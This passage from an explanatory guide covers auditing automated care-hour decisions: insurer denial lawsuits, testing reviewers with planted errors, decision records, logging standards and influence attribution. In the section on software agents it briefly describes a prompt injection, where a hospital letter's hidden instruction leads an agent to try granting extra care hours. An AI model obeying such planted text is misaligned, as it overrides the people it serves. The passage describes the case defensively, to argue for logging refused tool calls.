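The number of wrong denials could then be anything from 18 to 9,998. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the share of all denials that were wrong is far below 90%. But some of the people with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal, so we can't infer the overall share from the reversal rate, however high it is.

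A reversal may not prove an error either. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth stops contesting appeals that reach a judge, and a company may concede a case because conceding costs little. A failed appeal also doesn't prove that the denial was right. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, won one appeal on 27 September 2023 and lost the next on 10 October. According to the complaint, she still could not walk, and a metal frame held her leg immobile until her next operation.

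A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate, and so is a sudden rise in denials. CEPR's *Senate Report Shows How Medicare Advantage Giants Lie to Seniors* takes its figures from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise followed the introduction of nH Predict, but timing alone does not show that the tool caused it. The figures also cover requests for admission, some of them to types of facility where UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool.

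#### Where the case stands

No court has decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving claims, about breach of contract, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing the appeals process, since the company allegedly issued new denials to people who won and paid the few who got far in the process. At that stage the judge had to take these allegations as true, so the ruling is not evidence for them.

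In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 (*Order*, 2026). The company must also produce its AI Review Board's documents about the tool, but not the source code. Any organisation that relies on human review should expect a court to ask for the same records.

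The court has not certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. They have until 31 December 2026 to request certification. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) requires the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The other dispute turns on time. In March 2023 Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica, two news organisations that worked together on the story, reported on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to compare a patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments it considered acceptable for it. When the two did not match, the system flagged the claim, and a company doctor could sign the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2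 seconds on each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours

At the 25 minutes that the home-care agency allows for a cut, the same number of reviews would take 125,000 hours.

Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and that nobody goes without care because of the review, since it takes place after treatment. Patients can still be billed, however. Some of them sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue. As in the Minnesota ruling, the judge assessed the plaintiffs' allegations as written, not the evidence.

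If the reported average is right, the doctors cannot have read the patients' records in most of these cases. The denials may still have been justified, since a simple rule can correctly reject a claim in a fraction of a second. Nobody has published a fresh review of a random sample of the 300,000 cases, so there is no reliable estimate of how many patients were owed money.

### What a deployer can measure

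A deployer can see its own files, so it doesn't have to depend on leaks. Most organisations can make six measurements, but five of them are easy to misread.

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it doesn't show what share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose the agency's caseworkers override 36 of the year's 3,600 proposed cuts, or 1%, and are right each time. They caught 80% of the errors if 45 of the cuts were wrong, but only 5% if 720 were wrong. A high rate is no more reliable as a sign of good review, as the 45% rate in the Commission's experiment shows. The rate is most useful when it changes suddenly or when one caseworker's rate differs greatly from the others'.

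A very short time on a case can show that no review took place, but a long time does not show that one did, because a caseworker may leave a file open over lunch. The average can also hide very short reviews. If half the reviews take 49 minutes and half take one minute, the average is 25 minutes, which looks adequate. The agency should therefore look at the shortest reviews and check the telephone log for each.

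Agreement between independent reviewers sounds more demanding than it is. If two caseworkers each approve 95% of cuts without reading them, they will agree by chance in

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases.

If two assessments agree in 92% of cases when chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, they have achieved only (92 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5), or about 16%, of the possible agreement beyond chance, a figure called Cohen's kappa. When they disagree on a question of fact, at least one must be wrong, but agreement may only mean that both relied on the same outdated entry.

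Each successful appeal reveals an error, and the agency should trace its cause. If 100 of the 3,600 people appeal and 60 of them win, the agency knows about 60 wrongful cuts but doesn't know how many of the other 3,500 cuts were wrong. To estimate the overall error rate, it has to take a random sample of all cuts, including those nobody appealed, and recheck the facts using sources outside the file.

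Later outcomes give a similarly incomplete picture. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes a worked example about software that scores job interviews, and it lists the future job performance of the people hired as one outcome. The main risk in the example is that the software underrates suitable applicants, but an employer will never learn how well the applicants it rejected would have done.

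### Planting errors

The sixth measurement is to add files with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers find. Airports similarly add images of fictional weapons to baggage scans. As in an experiment, the agency knows the correct answer for these files, which it can't get from ordinary statistics.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) shows that, without a known correct answer, it is hard to tell whether a machine has unduly influenced a reviewer. The paper concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable proof. For matters of fact, such as whether a relative lives in the home, an agency can also test reviewers by planting errors. Planted errors work less well for judgements. If two competent assessors could reasonably rate someone's mobility at 4 or 5, the agency should not plant a 4 and mark the reviewer wrong for leaving it.

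The agency creates 50 fictional applicants, each with a proposed cut based on one false entry. It also creates 50 whose proposed cuts are correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Reviewers know that tests take place but cannot tell which files are tests. Someone has to answer the telephone as the applicant, or caseworkers who properly call to check an entry will lose marks. At 25 minutes each, the 100 files take about 42 hours, less than 3% of the 1,500 hours that single review takes in a year.

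A catch counts only if the caseworker identifies the false entry. Suppose they catch 30 of the 50, which is 60%. With so few files, luck could have moved the result a good deal either way. A standard formula for this, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share caught, n is the number of files, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, this gives

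(0.638 ± 0.141) ÷ 1.077 = 0.46 to 0.72

The true catch rate is plausibly between about 46% and 72%. If the agency repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. The formula treats the files as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if one careless reviewer handled many of them. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones.

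If 10% of the 3,600 cuts proposed each year are wrong, that makes 360. At a catch rate of 60%, caseworkers stop 216 of them and approve 144. Across the interval for the catch rate, the number they approve ranges from about 100 to 194. If each of the 144 people loses four hours of care a week, as Ms R. would, together they lose almost 30,000 hours in a year.

### What the agency should do with a 60% result

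A larger test would narrow the interval, but the agency has no reason to wait for one. Even if its caseworkers catch 72% of errors, they still miss more than a quarter. The agency should first look at which errors they missed.

| Planted error | Files | Caught | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document in the file contradicts the entry | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Only a call to the applicant would expose it | 30 | 12 | 40% | 25% to 58% |

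In this example, the caseworkers read the files well but miss what the files leave out. The agency should check whether they made the call in the 18 cases they missed. If they skipped it, they probably had too little time or thought it optional, and a general reminder to be careful would not help. If they called but did not ask who lives in the home, the agency should change the questions. The scores should not go into anyone's appraisal, because with four people sharing the tests, each would have handled only about 12 planted errors, too few to judge them by.

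While the agency fixes the review, it should stop the software from proposing cuts based on an unconfirmed entry about a relative, and keep the people affected on their current hours. It should also telephone everyone who has already lost hours because of such an entry, since the same reviewers approved those cuts.

The agency should then test again with new files, against a standard it has set in advance. If it wants the lower end of the interval to be at least 80%, its caseworkers must catch at least 46 of the next 50 errors, because catching 45 would put the lower end just under 79%. They must also approve most of the correct cuts. If they keep failing, the agency should stop the software from proposing these cuts, even though a person signs every one.

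## Recording each recommendation so that it can be reconstructed

Unless its software recorded the calls, the agency cannot check whether its caseworkers made the telephone call in the 18 test files they got wrong. The same is true of real cases, but questions about those may come years later, and the agency cannot predict which files they will concern. It therefore needs a decision record for every case, containing the inputs, the versions of the software and its rules, the recommendation, the review, the decision and the reasons.

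### Ms R.'s record

If the agency reviewed Ms R.'s case with a telephone call and a second caseworker, her record would look like this.

| Field | Ms R.'s record | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 4817, 2 March 2026, 09:14 | Which assessment is this? |
| Versions | Formula 7, table of levels 3, entries flagged after 12 months, no model or prompt | Which rules applied that day? |
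| Inputs | Four values, listed in the next table | What did the system know? |
| Output and confidence | 14 hours, no confidence score | What did it recommend? |
| Policy check | "Reduce hours" is "propose only", so sent to a caseworker | Was the system allowed to do this? |
| What the first reviewer saw | Assessor's report, hospital records, application form, flag on the relative's entry; the 14 hours only from 12 March, 14:21 | Could the reviewer have noticed the error? |
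| What the reviewer did | Called Ms R. on 10 March for eight minutes, received her signed statement on 12 March | Did a real review take place? |
| What the reviewer wrote | 18 hours at 14:20 on 12 March; override at 14:23: "Has lived alone since 1 October 2025" | Why did the reviewer depart from the recommendation? |
| Second reviewer | 18 hours on 13 March, without seeing the first reviewer's figure | Did anyone check independently? |
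| Decision | 18 hours, unchanged, with both caseworkers' names and their power to grant it | Who decided, and with what authority? |
| Notice | Letter of 16 March, copy stored | What did the agency tell her? |

The inputs need a table of their own, because each value has its own source, dates and label.

| Input | Value | Source | Last confirmed | Entered | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility need | 4 | Assessor's visit | 24 February 2026 | 25 February 2026 | Health; setting hours |
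| Hospital stays | 2 | Hospital records | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 | Health; setting hours |
| Dementia diagnosis | None | Family doctor | 20 February 2026 | 23 February 2026 | Health; setting hours, choosing a carer |
| Relative in the home | Yes | Application form | 14 May 2023 | 16 May 2023 | Sensitive; setting hours |

The version numbers matter because rules change. Suppose version 6 of the formula deducted only three hours for a live-in relative. Someone who checked Ms R.'s case against version 6 would get 15 hours and might conclude that the software had miscalculated. If the agency used a language model, the record would also need the model's exact version, its instructions and its settings, because changing any of them can change the recommendation.

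The times show that the first caseworker saw the software's figure one minute after recording their own figure of 18 hours. The draft international standard on AI system logging, which the European standards body CEN has circulated as *Artificial intelligence* (2025), recommends keeping log entries in the order of events where technically feasible.

Developers can easily leave what the reviewer saw out of the record, because they tend to assume that the reviewer saw everything in the file. But if an earlier version of the screen did not show the age of an entry, a caseworker had little chance of noticing an outdated one. A screenshot would show what the caseworker saw, but it is hard to search and also captures unrelated information on the screen. The agency could instead store the version of the screen layout and a list of the documents the caseworker opened.

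A record should also show when a required step did not happen. CEN's draft European standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, includes in its definition of an event an expected change that does not occur. If a caseworker approves a cut without calling the applicant, the software should write "no call" instead of leaving the field blank, because a blank could also mean that the telephone system had failed to report the call.

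### Copying the inputs or pointing to them

The agency can store either a copy of each input or a pointer to where the original is kept. Pointers avoid creating a second set of health data, but if the original changes, they no longer lead to the input that was used.

Suppose the record contains only a pointer to the hospital's database. A year later the hospital discovers that it entered one of Ms R.'s stays twice and deletes the duplicate. Anyone who follows the pointer now finds one stay and calculates 8 + 8 + 1 − 4 = 13 hours. The software's sum was correct for the two stays it was given, but it now looks wrong.

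As a compromise for sensitive logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest storing a redacted summary and a hash (a short code calculated from the data), with a pointer to a fuller log that fewer people can open. In this example, the hash would show that the hospital's entry had changed, but nobody could reconstruct the full file from it, so the approach depends on someone keeping the original version.

Copies need little storage space. If the values for one case take up two kilobytes, a year's 12,000 assessments take up 24 megabytes. Privacy is a better argument against copying, especially for long documents. A discharge letter, for example, may describe illnesses that have nothing to do with home care.

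The agency should therefore copy the values that the formula used and point to the documents they came from. Each pointer should lead to a numbered version in an archive that keeps old versions when someone corrects a document. A pointer to another organisation's database is safe only if that organisation has agreed to keep old versions too.

### Two dates for each fact

Ms R.'s relative moved out on 30 September 2025, but the agency did not correct its file until 12 March 2026. The agency needs both dates. In database terminology, a fact's valid time is the period in which it is true, and its transaction time is the period in which the database contains it. After the correction, the agency's file has three rows.

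| Relative in the home | Period the entry describes | When the file contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | From 14 May 2023, no end date | 16 May 2023 to 12 March 2026 |
| Yes | 14 May 2023 to 30 September 2025 | Since 12 March 2026 |
| No | Since 1 October 2025 | Since 12 March 2026 |

An auditor can see from the first row that the agency believed the figure was 14 hours when the software ran on 2 March, and from the last row that the true figure that day was 18.

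The file would be misleading if it held only one of the two dates. If the agency kept only the date of the correction, it would look as if the relative had lived with Ms R. until 12 March and the recommendation had been right. If it kept only the date of the move, it would look as if the agency had known since October that she lived alone and had proposed the cut anyway.

The date the agency received the information can also matter. If Ms R. had reported the move in a November letter that nobody opened, the agency would be at fault, and the three rows would not show it.

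The two dates also help the agency find other people affected by similar mistakes. It can search for every recommendation made after a fact had changed but before the file was corrected, then rerun the formula with the corrected value.

### Writing the record before or after the action

If software acts before writing its record, a crash between the two steps leaves an action that nobody can trace. Writing the record first prevents this, but every action then has to wait for the storage device.

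In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) tested a prototype that checks each request against a fixed rule and returns a signed receipt. When the prototype replied before the record was safely on disk, the median request took 0.14 milliseconds and the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second. When it waited for the disk, the median rose to 16 milliseconds and the rate fell to about 240 requests a second.

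For the home-care agency this is a trivial cost:

12,000 assessments × 0.016 seconds = 192 seconds a year

The test used a single computer and one simple rule, so a real system might be much slower. Even if each record took a hundred times as long, though, an assessment would take only 1.6 seconds longer. A company that approves thousands of card payments a second has a harder choice, and it has reason to doubt claims that logging in the background solves the problem without drawbacks. Beshane rebuilt the prototype because its released version had not matched the performance reported in an earlier paper.

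Writing the record first may leave a record of an action that never took place. If the software records "letter sent" and then crashes before sending the letter, the agency's record will wrongly show that Ms R. was sent one. The usual solution is to write two entries, one before the action ("about to send the letter") and one after it ("sent"). If the second entry is missing, someone has to check whether the letter was sent.

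#### When the record cannot be written

Beshane's prototype stops if it can't write the record, for example because of a full disk or a broken connection, since carrying on would leave a gap in the sequence of records. This is the right response for proposed cuts, because people keep their current hours until the software works again.

Urgent help should not have to wait until the system can record the decision. If an applicant has just come home from hospital and needs care that evening, a caseworker should be able to grant it, note the decision on paper, and enter it later with the times of both the decision and the entry. A hospital needs a similar arrangement because its patients cannot wait for a record to be saved.

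The agency should decide in advance how the system will handle logging failures at each level in its table. CEN's text of the draft international standard requires developers to document how their system handles these failures, including what it does when the memory for logs is full.

### What to add for software agents

A software agent may take many steps before it recommends anything, and an error can arise at any of them.

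Surapani and colleagues describe the chain of authority behind an agent's action. It runs from the person who requests a task to the organisation that deploys the agent, then to the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool that carries out the action. They characterise each tool call by its chain, operation, target, arguments, permitted scope, time and session, and the evidence of where its content came from. This also works as a list of fields. When an agent looks up Ms R.'s hospital stays, the entry might be:

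- Chain: first caseworker, home-care agency, assessment agent, document-reading agent, hospital records
- Operation and target: read Ms R.'s hospital stays
- Scope: this file only, until the end of 10 March
- Check: allowed
- Result: two discharge letters, stored as received

Surapani and colleagues distinguish who gave an agent its authority from where its information came from. The difference matters when the permissions check stops an agent from obeying a letter's hidden instruction to award 30 hours. A log of only the chain of authority would show that an agent working for the caseworker had tried to grant Ms R. 12 extra hours, which might cast suspicion on the caseworker. If the log also showed that the agent made the attempt straight after reading the letter, investigators would know to examine the letter. The agency should therefore log refused calls too.

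For retrieved documents, the record needs to include the passages the model received as well as the search terms, because the same search may return different passages after someone adds a document. The record should also include passages that the recommendation never mentions. Further tests are needed to determine whether a passage affected the outcome.

The tools can change as well. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and agents increasingly discover tools while they work. Each entry should therefore include the tool's version and the description the agent was given. Bengio and colleagues regard the management of groups of agents as an area of ongoing research.

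### Replaying a past case

Replay means running a past case again with the stored inputs and versions to check whether it produces the same recommendation. With the home-care formula, anyone can do this on paper. If replaying Ms R.'s record did not produce 14, an input or the version would be wrong or missing. The agency could replay a few random records each month to find such errors while people still remember the cases.

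A replay has to run in isolation, or it could send Ms R. a second letter. If the system is an agent, the replay should feed it the stored results of its tool calls, because a new search would return today's documents instead of those from March.

Replay is less conclusive with language models, which usually generate text partly at random. A developer can often reduce the randomness through the model's settings, but the same request may still produce different answers, for example because processing it alongside other requests can change how calculations are rounded.

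The agency can then replay the case many times and count the results. Suppose the record contains a recommendation of 14 hours, but none of 100 replays produces it. If the model really gave that answer 3% of the time, the chance of never seeing it would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048, or about 5%.

The recorded answer was therefore either very unusual or caused by something missing from the record, such as a different instruction. If the replayed answers range from 12 to 18 hours, the agency has found a more serious problem, because an applicant's care depends partly on luck.

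If another company hosts the model, the agency usually has no copy of it, and the company may update the model without changing its name. The agency should request a dated version where the company offers one, and store any version identifier returned with each answer. Its contract should require the company to give notice before withdrawing a version.

Once a model has been withdrawn, nobody outside the company can replay its cases. Before then, the agency can run a fixed set of test files through the model, changing one input at a time, and keep the results. These would later show how the model generally treated an entry about a relative, but not how it treated an unusual, untested file. The original record therefore has to be complete enough to be useful without replay.

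A successful replay shows that the stored inputs and version can produce the stored recommendation, but not that they did so at the time or that the recommendation was right. Replaying Ms R.'s case would produce 14 hours every time, because it would use the same false entry.

### Recording changes to the system

Ms R.'s record shows that version 7 of the formula applied to her, but not who approved that version or on what evidence. Those facts concern thousands of people, so they belong in separate audit trail entries that each decision record can refer to.

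Ojewale and colleagues set out what such entries should cover for language models. Their trail begins with the data used to train a model and continues through the choice of a base model, its adaptation and testing, its release, and the monitoring of incidents. At each stage it combines technical events with decisions by people, which have three types:

- An approval authorises something, such as using a dataset or releasing a version.
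- A waiver permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or purpose.
- An attestation is a formal statement, for example that the tests are complete.

Each of these entries records the person responsible, their reasons, what the decision applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents. If the home-care agency suspended the 12-month flag for old entries because caseworkers were overloaded, a waiver would show who agreed to the suspension and when it was due to end. Without the waiver, the missing flags in that period would look like a technical fault.

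The proposed architecture has three parts. Small programs called emitters sit inside existing software and report events as they happen. A store appends each report to a log in which later changes can be detected. An interface lets auditors check that the log is intact, filter it, compare two versions of a system, and export the entries they need. All entries have the same basic fields, and an industry can add its own rules, such as requiring an approval before any release.

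The design also covers systems that several companies build together. A supplier that does not want to share its logs can give the deployer a signed reference to an entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model's version. An auditor can then confirm that the two companies' records belong together without seeing the supplier's data.

Ojewale and colleagues built part of this as a free software library. The library records model training through a small addition to a widely used training program, and logs requests to a running model. Managers can enter approvals, waivers and attestations from a command line without changing the software's code. A checking program reads the log and reports the first entry that does not match.

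The library shows that developers can add such a trail without rebuilding their systems, but the paper doesn't test whether the trail helps anyone. No organisation used it in a field trial, and no auditor tried to solve a case with it. The paper also gives no measurements of how much it slows a system down. It calls for studies of how auditors and developers would use such records and whether having them changes anyone's behaviour.

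The design also works better for questions about a system than for questions about a person. Its basic fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment, but not the case. The library logs hashes of requests and answers, with an optional short preview, so by default it would not preserve the entry about Ms R.'s relative. In one of the paper's hypothetical incidents, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank can tell from the trail which version was running and who approved it, but still has to analyse other logs and interview staff to learn why this customer received that advice. The home-care agency would need to add a case number and the fields in Ms R.'s record.

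### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must make it possible to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification
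2. helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
3. helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies which fields to log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must be able to record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) points out that the Act prescribes neither fields nor a format for any other high-risk system. Article 12 therefore does not expressly require a system that recommends cuts in home care to record who reviewed its recommendations.

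The gap is partly deliberate, because Article 12 is about whether a system works as intended. Under the draft European standard, traceability means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough of how a system functioned to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. If the agency replaced its formula with a learned model that also recommended 14 hours for Ms R., the model could pass both tests even though the recommendation relied on a false input.

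CEN's draft does require more where the stakes are higher. For example, if an identified hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The international draft comes somewhat closer to Ms R.'s needs, since it lists redress for users among the possible objectives of logging and gives a user's override as an example of an event. But it largely lets developers choose which events to log, based on their assessment of risk. It also says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That is a good reason to leave room for new fields in the record and to note which version of its format applied to each case.

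#### The unfinished standards

According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), in June 2026 the international logging standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the AI Act. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the European standard's expected publication date, about six months before the duties begin for the Act's listed uses.

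Developers have a strong reason to want a finished standard, because once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The first standard cited under the AI Act was EN 18286, in October 2026. It covers quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption applies to Article 17, so it does not help a developer prove that its logs satisfy Article 12.

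*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the July amendment, lists slow progress on standards among the stated reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The drafting of AI standards has also drawn criticism for its secrecy, and in November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Meanwhile, some national authorities have issued their own advice. *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* (Valín, 2026) describes a technical guide on logging published by Spain's AI supervisor.

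A deployer has less reason to wait, because the fields it needs to answer an applicant's questions go beyond what either draft is likely to require. But it depends on the developer, whose software has to capture most of those fields, so the home-care agency should list them in its contract before it buys a system and ask for the complete record of a test case before it accepts delivery. If the software overwrites an old entry without saving its date, the agency cannot recover that date when Ms R. complains.

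## Finding out which data influenced the outcome

Because the home-care formula is simple, anyone with Ms R.'s record can work out which input lowered her recommendation to 14 hours. If the agency used a learned model, the record would not be enough to work this out, and "the system used her health data" could mean four different things.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The data were available | The software could open Ms R.'s hospital letters | The permissions and data list in force that day |
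| The system read them | It loaded "hospital stays: 2" for her assessment | A log entry with the value |
| They changed this output | Without the relative's entry, the result would have been 18 | A second run of the case without the entry |
| They shaped the model | A model learned to deduct hours for relatives from old awards | Retraining without those awards, or an estimate of the effect |

Influence is the difference that a piece of data made to an outcome, so a system can read a file that has no influence. Data can also influence an outcome after the system has lost access to it. If an agency trained a model on old awards and then deleted the records, those awards would still affect the model's recommendations for new applicants.

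Some complaints depend on which data was read, and others on which data changed the output. If the agency has no legal basis for reading psychiatric notes, reading them is wrong even if they didn't affect the output. Someone who has lost hours of care and wants them back needs to know what changed the output.

### What provenance can establish

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and how it reached the system. It is usually described using PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a database entry. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

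In Ms R.'s case, the application form from May 2023 is an entity. A clerk (an agent) typed it into the database (an activity), which produced the entry "relative: yes" (another entity). The run of formula 7 on 2 March 2026 used that entry and three others to generate the recommendation. PROV has standard names for these links, including "used", "was generated by", "was derived from" and "acted on behalf of", so software from different suppliers can exchange the descriptions.

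Data lineage applies the same idea to whole tables and columns. If the hospital discovered that its nightly export had counted some stays twice in February, the agency could use the lineage to find every assessment that relied on that export. For software agents, the map has to cover more than documents. Surapani and colleagues' information and provenance graph also includes the agent's instructions, stored memories and tool call results.

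A complete provenance graph can prove that data were available and that the system read them, but not that they affected the outcome. In Ms R.'s graph, the link from the dementia entry to the recommendation looks the same as the link from the relative's entry. If a developer edited the formula to multiply the dementia entry by zero, the software would still read the entry and the graph would not change. PROV's vocabulary can mislead because its "was influenced by" link covers every kind of connection, including mere use.

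Provenance is more useful for ruling out influence than for establishing it. If the run didn't use a record, or anything derived from it, the record cannot have changed the output directly. The agency could use provenance to show that its software never read Ms R.'s ethnic origin, although another field might still act as a proxy for it.

### Removing an input and running the case again

To find out whether an input changed the output, the agency can replay the case without it. Researchers call this ablation.

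| Change to Ms R.'s file | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Remove the relative's entry | 18 |
| Remove the dementia field, which says "none" | 14 |
| Remove both hospital stays | 12 |
| Set mobility need to 0 | 6 |

Removing the relative's entry, the only false one, restores all four hours.

These results apply to the recommendation, not to the decision. Ms R. kept her 18 hours because her caseworkers found the error. If a caseworker had approved 14 instead, nobody could rerun that decision to see whether the software's figure had swayed them. The best evidence would be the figure the caseworker recorded before seeing the software's.

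#### Two records that hide each other

Suppose a variant of the formula deducts three hours if the file contains a psychiatric note or a psychiatric prescription, on the theory that another service supports such people, and that Ms R.'s file contains both. The software now recommends 11 hours.

If the agency removes only the note, the prescription still triggers the deduction and the result is still 11. The result is also 11 if the agency removes only the prescription. It rises to 14 only when both are removed. An agency that tested one record at a time could correctly report that removing either one alone made no difference, even though Ms R.'s psychiatric history lowered the recommendation by three hours.

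The opposite mistake occurs if the formula makes the deduction only when the file contains both records. Removing either record then restores three hours, so someone who added the two effects would conclude that the records had reduced her hours by six.

| Records left in the file | Deduction if either is enough | Deduction if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Note only | 3 | 0 |
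| Prescription only | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

The agency should therefore remove related records together as well as one at a time. The provenance graph can help identify which records are related, since a prescription and a note from the same appointment share a source.

### Sharing out the effect with Shapley values

The Shapley value is the best-known way to divide a joint effect among several inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. It starts from a file without the inputs, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes when its turn comes. For input i among n inputs, with v(S) as the result when only the inputs in S are present, the value is

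φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i.

With the psychiatric note and the prescription there are only two orders:

- If the note comes first, it changes the result by −3 and the prescription then changes it by 0.
- If the prescription comes first, it changes the result by −3 and the note then changes it by 0.

The note and the prescription each have a value of (−3 + 0) ÷ 2 = −1.5. These add up to the true total of −3, as Shapley values always do, whereas single removals gave a total of zero.

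Ms R. would gain nothing if the agency deleted only the note, even though its Shapley value is −1.5. If the formula cut her hours only when both records were present, the Shapley values would still be −1.5 each, but deleting the note would restore all three hours. Shapley values therefore can't show whether correcting a single record would help, so someone deciding which record to dispute needs the results of the removals themselves.

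#### The cost

An exact calculation needs a result for every combination of inputs, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n inputs. Four inputs need 16 runs, 20 need about a million, and 30 need more than a billion. Analysts usually sample random orders of the inputs instead. In the example with the note and the prescription, 1,000 random orders would usually put the estimate within about 0.1 hours of −1.5.

None of this is necessary for the agency's actual formula, which only adds and subtracts, so each input's Shapley value equals the effect of removing that input alone.

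#### The choice of baseline

Removing a value always means replacing it with another, even if only with zero. Suppose the average applicant has a mobility need of 3 and one hospital stay, 20% of applicants have a dementia diagnosis, and 40% have a relative on file. The average recommendation is then 8 + 6 + 1 + 0.6 − 1.6 = 14 hours.

| Input | Effect compared with an empty file | Effect compared with the average applicant |
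|---|---|---|
| Mobility need | +8 | +2 |
| Hospital stays | +2 | +1 |
| Dementia diagnosis | 0 | −0.6 |
| Relative in the home | −4 | −2.4 |
| Total | +6 (from 8 to 14) | 0 (from 14 to 14) |

Both columns are correct Shapley values for the formula used in Ms R.'s case. Mobility need matters most when her file is compared with an empty one, but the relative matters most when it is compared with the average applicant's. In the second comparison, the absence of a dementia diagnosis also counts against her. An organisation that chose the baseline after seeing the results could pick whichever result suited it, so it should fix the baseline in its rules beforehand. When someone disputes an entry, it makes sense to compare it with the value they say is true.

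#### Correlated inputs

Suppose every applicant with a psychiatric note also has a prescription, and vice versa, and the agency trains a model on past cases. One version of the model might deduct three hours for the note and ignore the prescription, while another might deduct three hours for the prescription and ignore the note. Both would make the same recommendation for every real applicant. Removing the note would change the first model's recommendation by three hours and leave the second's unchanged, but to run that test the agency would have to invent an applicant with a prescription and no note, a combination no real applicant has.

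Some methods avoid such unrealistic files by filling each gap with values typical of similar people. Because the prescription reveals that there is also a note, these methods assign the prescription close to −1.5 hours if records with both are rare, even in the version of the software that ignores the prescription. This result reasonably describes what information the recommendation reflects, but it is wrong as evidence of which field the software relied on.

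Two competent analysts can disagree about which data influenced an outcome without either making an error. A report on influence should therefore state the method and baseline, and give the results of the most important data removals so that others can check them.

### Which passages moved a language model

If the agency used a language model to search Ms R.'s documents and recommend hours, it could still use ablation by withholding one retrieved passage at a time. It would need to run each version repeatedly because the answers vary. If the model recommended 14 hours in 90 of 100 runs with the old application form and in 20 of 100 runs without it, the form would have raised the chance of that recommendation by 70 percentage points, give or take about 10.

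Researchers usually measure a finer effect, the change in the probability the model assigns to its original answer. ContextCite, a method from 2024, withholds random combinations of passages and fits a simple linear model to the results, which gives each passage a score. *Tokengeist* (2026) points out that a high score means the answer becomes less probable without the passage, and does not show that the model attended to it. The paper also covers agents that work in several steps, where a passage may affect an early note, which may then affect the final answer. For all four models tested, tracing backwards step by step was more accurate on every measure than scoring all the sources at once.

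These methods often need more access than a deployer has. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that ContextCite requires the model's full output probabilities, so it was run on a local machine in the paper's experiments. An agency that rents a model may have to compare the recommended hours instead of probabilities, which is cruder but closer to what Ms R. cares about.

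The other obstacle is the amount of computation, because testing every piece of a prompt separately takes one run per piece. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate all these effects in a number of runs that depends on the acceptable error, regardless of the prompt's length. It also proves that no method of the same general type can do much better. The guarantee holds if the model's output changes smoothly enough as one gradually turns down parts of the prompt. The method needs access to the model's internal workings. The paper's test used a small retrieval task and a model with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

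#### When the model already knows

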